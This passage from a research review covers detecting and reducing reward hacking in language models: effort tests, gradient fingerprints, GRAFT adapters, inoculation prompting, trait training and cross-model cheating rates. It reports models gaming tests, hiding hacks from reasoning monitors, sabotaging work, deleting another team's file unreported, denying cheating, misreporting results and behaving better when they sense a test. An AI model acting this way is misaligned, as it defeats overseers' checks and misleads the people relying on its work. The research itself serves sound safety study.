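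To test this, the researchers trained small open models on tasks with planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In others, the grader accepted any negative number. The researchers judged that a model had relied on a leaked answer if it failed when they replaced that answer with a wrong one. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one comparison on leaked answers, the effort test came close to 1 in mathematics, while a language model reading the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On code, the effort test scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

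The test can also help find a loophole that nobody has described. The researchers trained a model on data that leaked the answers to about a quarter of the problems, sorted its responses into two groups by effort score, and asked a language model what distinguished them. The language model correctly pointed to the problem numbers, but it failed to do so when the groups came from the detector that reads reasoning.

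The effort test depends on the hack being less work than the task. OpenAI's o3 searched a grader's memory for the answer, which may have taken as much reasoning as writing an honest program. The test also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess without much reasoning, and it is less sensitive if the model was already hacking before reinforcement learning. But more elaborate hacks have to appear in the written reasoning more often, so a detector that reads the reasoning may catch some hacks that the test misses.

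### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look instead at how training on an answer would change the model. They use the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely. They hypothesize that the gradients of hacks and genuine solutions point in different directions even when the text looks the same.

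A full gradient has billions of entries, so the method adds small sets of extra parameters to the five layers that change the model's internal activity most, and computes the gradient for those parameters alone. A random projection compresses the result to 1,024 numbers, called a fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Someone inspects the 16 most typical answers in each group and decides which group contains the hacks. Every other answer gets a score based on which group it is closer to. In the experiments, a strong language model inspected the answers without being told what the loophole was.

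On code with leaked solutions, this method reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the effort test and 0.1 for a language model reading the reasoning. The researchers also tested the three methods on a different kind of hack, in which a model guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice logic puzzle and attaches faulty reasoning. The scores, in the same order, were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody had planted this loophole, since any multiple-choice test has it. However, GPT-5 decided which answers were hacks, rather than an experiment.

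The method carries over to new kinds of hack partly because it forms and inspects new groups for every dataset. The inspection is its weak point. The algorithm always returns two groups, even when there are no hacks to separate. On code, the inspecting model judged 94 to 100 per cent of the typical answers in the better group to be genuine, but a test that swapped in wrong hints put the share for the whole group at only 55 to 59 per cent. The model had still picked the right group, since the share for the other was below 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell once hacks made up more than nine tenths of the answers, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. A developer would therefore have to run the method early, while hacking is still spreading.

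### Hacks from a new source

*RH-Detect* is the broadest test of whether detectors catch unfamiliar hacks. It tested six ordinary language models as detectors on about 5,000 answers from six of the public collections it combines. The best model scored an AUC of 0.962 overall. But on two collections of long agent transcripts, one from METR and one from Deshpande and colleagues, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These two collections differ from the others in length, format and labelling, so the cause is unclear. They also most closely resemble the work developers now give their models.

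The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect hacks, using five of the six collections, and tested it on the one left out. The table gives its AUC.

| Collection left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles with tests that the model can edit | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Code problems and literary questions | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Prompts that invite deceptive shortcuts | 0.977 | 0.982 |
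| METR's agent transcripts | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Deshpande and colleagues' coding transcripts | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Short tasks that state an exploitable metric | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Training helped on five of the six, though hardly at all on some, and made detection much worse on the sixth. Detectors did even worse when the answer format changed. A detector trained on open-ended answers scored 0.997 on new answers of that kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than chance and worse than the 0.587 it scored before training. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on those and 0.492 on open-ended answers. A developer who tested such a detector only on hacks like the ones it was trained on would think it almost perfect.

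### From planted objectives to natural ones

Planted objectives differ from natural ones mostly in ways that make an audit easier. Somebody chose the planted behaviour and can describe it in a sentence, so an auditor's guess can match it. A natural incentive may have no such description, as with the earlier example of a reward model that favoured answers with both confidence and a source, or neither. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a habit from ordinary training may be spread more widely.

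Planted behaviours are also easy to trigger. AuditBench checked that each model showed its behaviour in scenarios written to bring it out. A natural behaviour can be as rare as the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, and an auditor can't report a behaviour it never sees. The auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. Only Rosu and Wang's training included models with nothing planted.

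Concealment, by contrast, makes planted quirks harder to find than natural ones, because the planted models had extra training to hide them and most natural quirks have had none. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5. The Decoder describes another natural case, in which a Claude model sometimes replied in the wrong language. Anthropic's tool for translating internal activity showed that the model had early on represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that the training data contained English prompts paired with foreign-language answers, and later found them. Both investigations succeeded, but the symptoms were already visible and the investigators only had to explain them.

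Developers therefore learn more from an auditor's failures on planted objectives than from its successes. An auditor that misses a behaviour that is easy to describe and trigger will probably miss rarer and vaguer ones too, unless it failed because the model was trained to conceal the planted objective.

Developers could also use the success rates to estimate how many faults an audit has missed. Suppose auditors like those in AuditBench find ten natural faults in a new model. If natural faults are as easy to find as behaviours taught with documents and the weaker training against confession, the auditors find about 51 per cent of them, so about ten remain. If they are as hard to find as behaviours taught with transcripts and the stronger training, the auditors find 22 per cent, so about 35 remain. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models best represent future ones,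 and they recommend testing auditing tools on many different kinds of model.

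## Training measures that do not need a complete list

Developers can separately fix each fault that an audit finds, by repairing the reward model, closing a loophole or penalising the behaviour. But a penalty acts only on detected behaviour, and it can strengthen the incentive for behaviour that escapes detection.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one task. Two are honest solutions, two use a hack that the developers can detect, one uses a hack they can't detect, and three fail. If every program that passes the tests scores 1, the average is 0.625 and the undetected hack scores 0.375 above it. If the developers instead give detected hacks a score of 0, the average falls to 0.375 and the undetected hack scores 0.625 above it. In training that compares each score with the group's average, this strengthens the push towards both the undetected hack and the honest solutions by two thirds,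 so the outcome depends on which is easier for the policy.

### A penalty on the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

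If hacks became more common at the same rate as those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks were therefore probably still visible to someone who read the reasoning closely, although a count of suspicious words alone would have suggested that hacking was disappearing.

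Google also examined a comparable run after it had stopped applying this pressure to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, though it comes from a single comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. More generally, once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, training favours behaviour that the monitor misses.

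### Hacks in removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method that uses a monitor that does not change the reward. GRAFT lets the model learn to hack but is meant to confine that learning to parameters that developers can delete afterwards.

Developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called adapters. During training, a monitor's classification of each rollout determines which adapter learns from it. After training, developers keep one adapter and delete the other.

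| Rollout | Adapter to keep | Adapter to delete |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it as a hack | No update | Update at double strength |
| The monitor does not flag it | Update | Update |
| It comes from a separate task that can't be hacked | Update | Switched off |

The last row is included because the model will eventually have to work without the second adapter. Some training without that adapter stops the model from relying on parameters it will lose.

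In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model played an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned both a solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping in easier numbers. The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

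Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7 per cent of attempts, and deleted the rule in 1.6 per cent. Ward and colleagues then compared several ways of training it:

- With a penalty for flagged hacks, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of attempts. The monitor would have reported no hacking at all.
- With GRAFT, the model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second adapter, it hardly hacked in any way. On a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.
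- With both adapters learning from every rollout, deleting one still left a hacking rate of about 22 per cent.

The third result shows that deleting an adapter does little unless the adapter has learned the hacks. This separates the monitor's contribution from the effect of deleting parameters.

Hacks that the monitor never caught did not appear because, in this game, a second trick could add little reward for a policy that already earned full reward with a fake test. The policy therefore rarely produced a second trick, and training rarely reinforced one. GRAFT prevented the undetected hacks from developing more than it removed them.

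That explanation can't account for every result. A much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, was trained on six toy tasks. In some of these tasks, undetected hacks kept appearing throughout training and GRAFT still reduced them. One of these tasks asked simple questions and gave a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed" in answers about colour. The monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed", for example by writing that a banana is indeed yellow.

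Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms. The adapter that has learned to hack may already make an undetected hack so probable that rewarding it changes little, or the adapter may absorb most of the change. They say their evidence for both is limited.

The researchers also tried a version of GRAFT for supervised finetuning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The training examples came from the Terminal Wrench collection of agent transcripts. Half of them contained hacks, and the researchers labelled one in five of those as hacks. They then explicitly told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each cheated on roughly 30 per cent of the tasks. No hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had hacking rates below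 5 per cent and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers did only one training run for each method.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. They also chose tasks in which a penalty was known to backfire, and did not measure how often that happens in practice. GRAFT often left the model worse at its task than a penalty did. Some useful skills may end up in the adapter that developers delete, and a policy that comes to hack in every rollout never practises honest work.

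GRAFT needs a sample of hacks rather than a complete list, but the sample has to resemble the rest, because what the second adapter learns from the hacks the monitor catches must carry over to those it misses. A monitor for cheating would not have flagged metaphors about goblins, so GRAFT would have left the habit of using them in place.

### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

Another approach is to assume that models will find some hacks and try to limit what else they learn from them. It came from a result that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. They gave a model documents about hacks that worked in the company's real coding environments, mixed with ordinary text, and then trained it in those environments by reinforcement learning. One of the hacks ended the program early with a code that signals success.

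The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Nobody had rewarded these behaviours, so even a full list of what each reward favours would have left them out.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread of misbehaviour from hacking to other situations with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, while a model that has permission learns only to do what the prompt allows.

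Inoculation prompting can also reduce hacking itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training a model on demonstrations of hacked tests, with prompts that asked for the hacks. The resulting model did not learn to hack without being asked, because the training prompts already accounted for the behaviour.

Ward and colleagues found inoculation prompting less reliable in the arithmetic game. The best of the several inoculation prompts they tried reduced the hacking without eliminating it, and left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. But when only half the prompts allowed hacking, which is probably closer to a real mixture of tasks, inoculation did as well as GRAFT and better than everything else they tested.

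A sentence that permits hacking in general is attractive mainly because it can cover hacks nobody has thought of. Like the "CHEAT:" label, though, it misses habits that the model doesn't recognise as hacks. It also doesn't correct the reward, so the model still cheats whenever it thinks it has permission.

### Attempts to reproduce the spread

The case for inoculation depends partly on how often hacking spreads, which varies a lot between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion, on programming-contest problems with three planted hacks.

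In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. In the other, the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented documents, and the prompt didn't mention the hacks. Both Olmo models learned to hack in this setting, but neither gpt-oss model did.

The misbehaviour that followed was inconsistent. In the second setting, the Olmo models misbehaved at average rates of 5.7 to 12.8 per cent across six tests. The highest average came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. On the other five tests, it misbehaved about 2.4 per cent of the time.

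Some of this misbehaviour may not have come from hacking. Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the hacks disabled, and the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. Training on the documents also made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not seen with its own documents. But the larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack than after the same training without hacks, which gives the original finding some support.

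Other open models have shown even less spread. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack a varied set of coding environments without reading any documents about the hacks. They cheated more on some unfamiliar coding tasks but scored about zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour. If the explanation for inoculation is right, adding a prompt partway through training that called hacking evil should have made the spread worse. It made almost no difference, though the models never mentioned the prompt and may have learned to ignore it.

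None of this refutes Anthropic's result. Its later model, trained on 80 hackable environments, also behaved badly well outside them. The differences might come from the models, the documents or the variety of hacks, and nobody has isolated the cause. Documents about "reward hacking" may teach a model to think of many tricks as one kind of misconduct, while a model that discovers the tricks by itself may just learn a set of useful tricks. For now, a developer can't be sure whether cheating on code will spread to other behavior. Inoculation is easy enough to be worth trying in either case.

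### Rewarding good conduct

If bad behaviour can spread from one domain to others, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits to reward, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, instead of listing behaviours to penalise.

A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, the user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. To answer well, the assistant should look for a safer way to do it and, if an update is unavoidable, limit it to a few robots and plan how to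 reverse it.

The researchers replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning data with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built by others, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

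Because the conversations covered so many domains, some of those evaluations may have resembled the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model in which the 5 per cent came entirely from conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were significant. On a test of hacking in impossible coding tasks, where higher scores are better, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. Its small gain on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance.

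This is the most direct evidence that a training measure can reduce hacks it never mentions. Conversations about medication don't directly teach a model to leave unit tests alone, but both presumably involve something like honesty about what one has and hasn't done. That honesty would also apply to hacks nobody has listed.

The effect is limited, since a score of 0.400 still leaves plenty of hacking. The idea also assumes that a few broad tendencies explain many behaviours, which the researchers' own measurements support only weakly. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was about 0.1, which is higher than chance would produce but much too low for one trait to predict most behaviour.

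The reported error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The multi-domain and health-only experiments found effects in the same direction, though, which makes a fluke less likely. A harder problem is that a reward-seeking model would also have earned the points for good conduct, and might do well on the other evaluations for the same reason.

One relevant test pressured both models to behave badly by telling them to act as a careless medical adviser. The trained model's answers worsened less than the other model's. If the trained model had merely followed the latest hint about what was wanted, its answers should have worsened just as much. But many graders also reward resisting a harmful instruction, so the test does not settle the matter.

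### How often the newest models hack

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026, compares 20 current models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with a score, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

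The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
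| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Hacking rates vary widely across the models in the table, so frequent hacking is not an unavoidable result of training a capable model. But the models differ in their data, graders, size and much else, so the table cannot show whether inoculation, trait training or any other single measure caused the low rates.

A low average can hide frequent hacking on one task, as with METR's tests of o3. Here, 0.8 per cent could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examines the records that agents leave while doing research, found that hacking depended heavily on the task. No agent hacked on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025, but an automated check flagged most runs on another benchmark. GPT models rarely hacked, and when they did,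 they usually repeated an experiment with different random seeds and reported the best result, which a search for tampered tests would miss.

Harder tasks also bring out more cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models difficult, unseen problems in an environment hardened against leaks. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then its deleted records, then the whole file system. The study did not include GPT models, so it is not evidence for or against Astra's low rate. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

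Models may also behave better because they notice they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

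The line might have led the model to infer that someone was watching, or it might have made it clearer that shortcuts were unwelcome. Either way, it changes what a low score means. Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 34 per cent of the rest. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, a benchmark will measure a cheating rate of just under 10 per cent, while users who give it similar work will see it cheat 34 per cent of the time.

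peralice calls these results tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. They include a second warning, about graders. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most tasks that the runs marked as cheating looked at first like mistakes by the grader. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. On peralice's benchmark as a whole, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests.

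A fall in measured hacking shows that models less often do what the grader can recognise, on the benchmark's tasks and under test conditions. That is real progress if, for example, it means agents delete fewer users' files. But it doesn't show whether a model has stopped hacking, hacks less visibly, or has learned to recognise tests. Checking the work itself instead of the model's account of it helps find hidden hacks. Repeating a task with and without signs of a test helps find models that behave differently when tested. Neither check would find an incentive unrelated to cheating, such as one for flattery.
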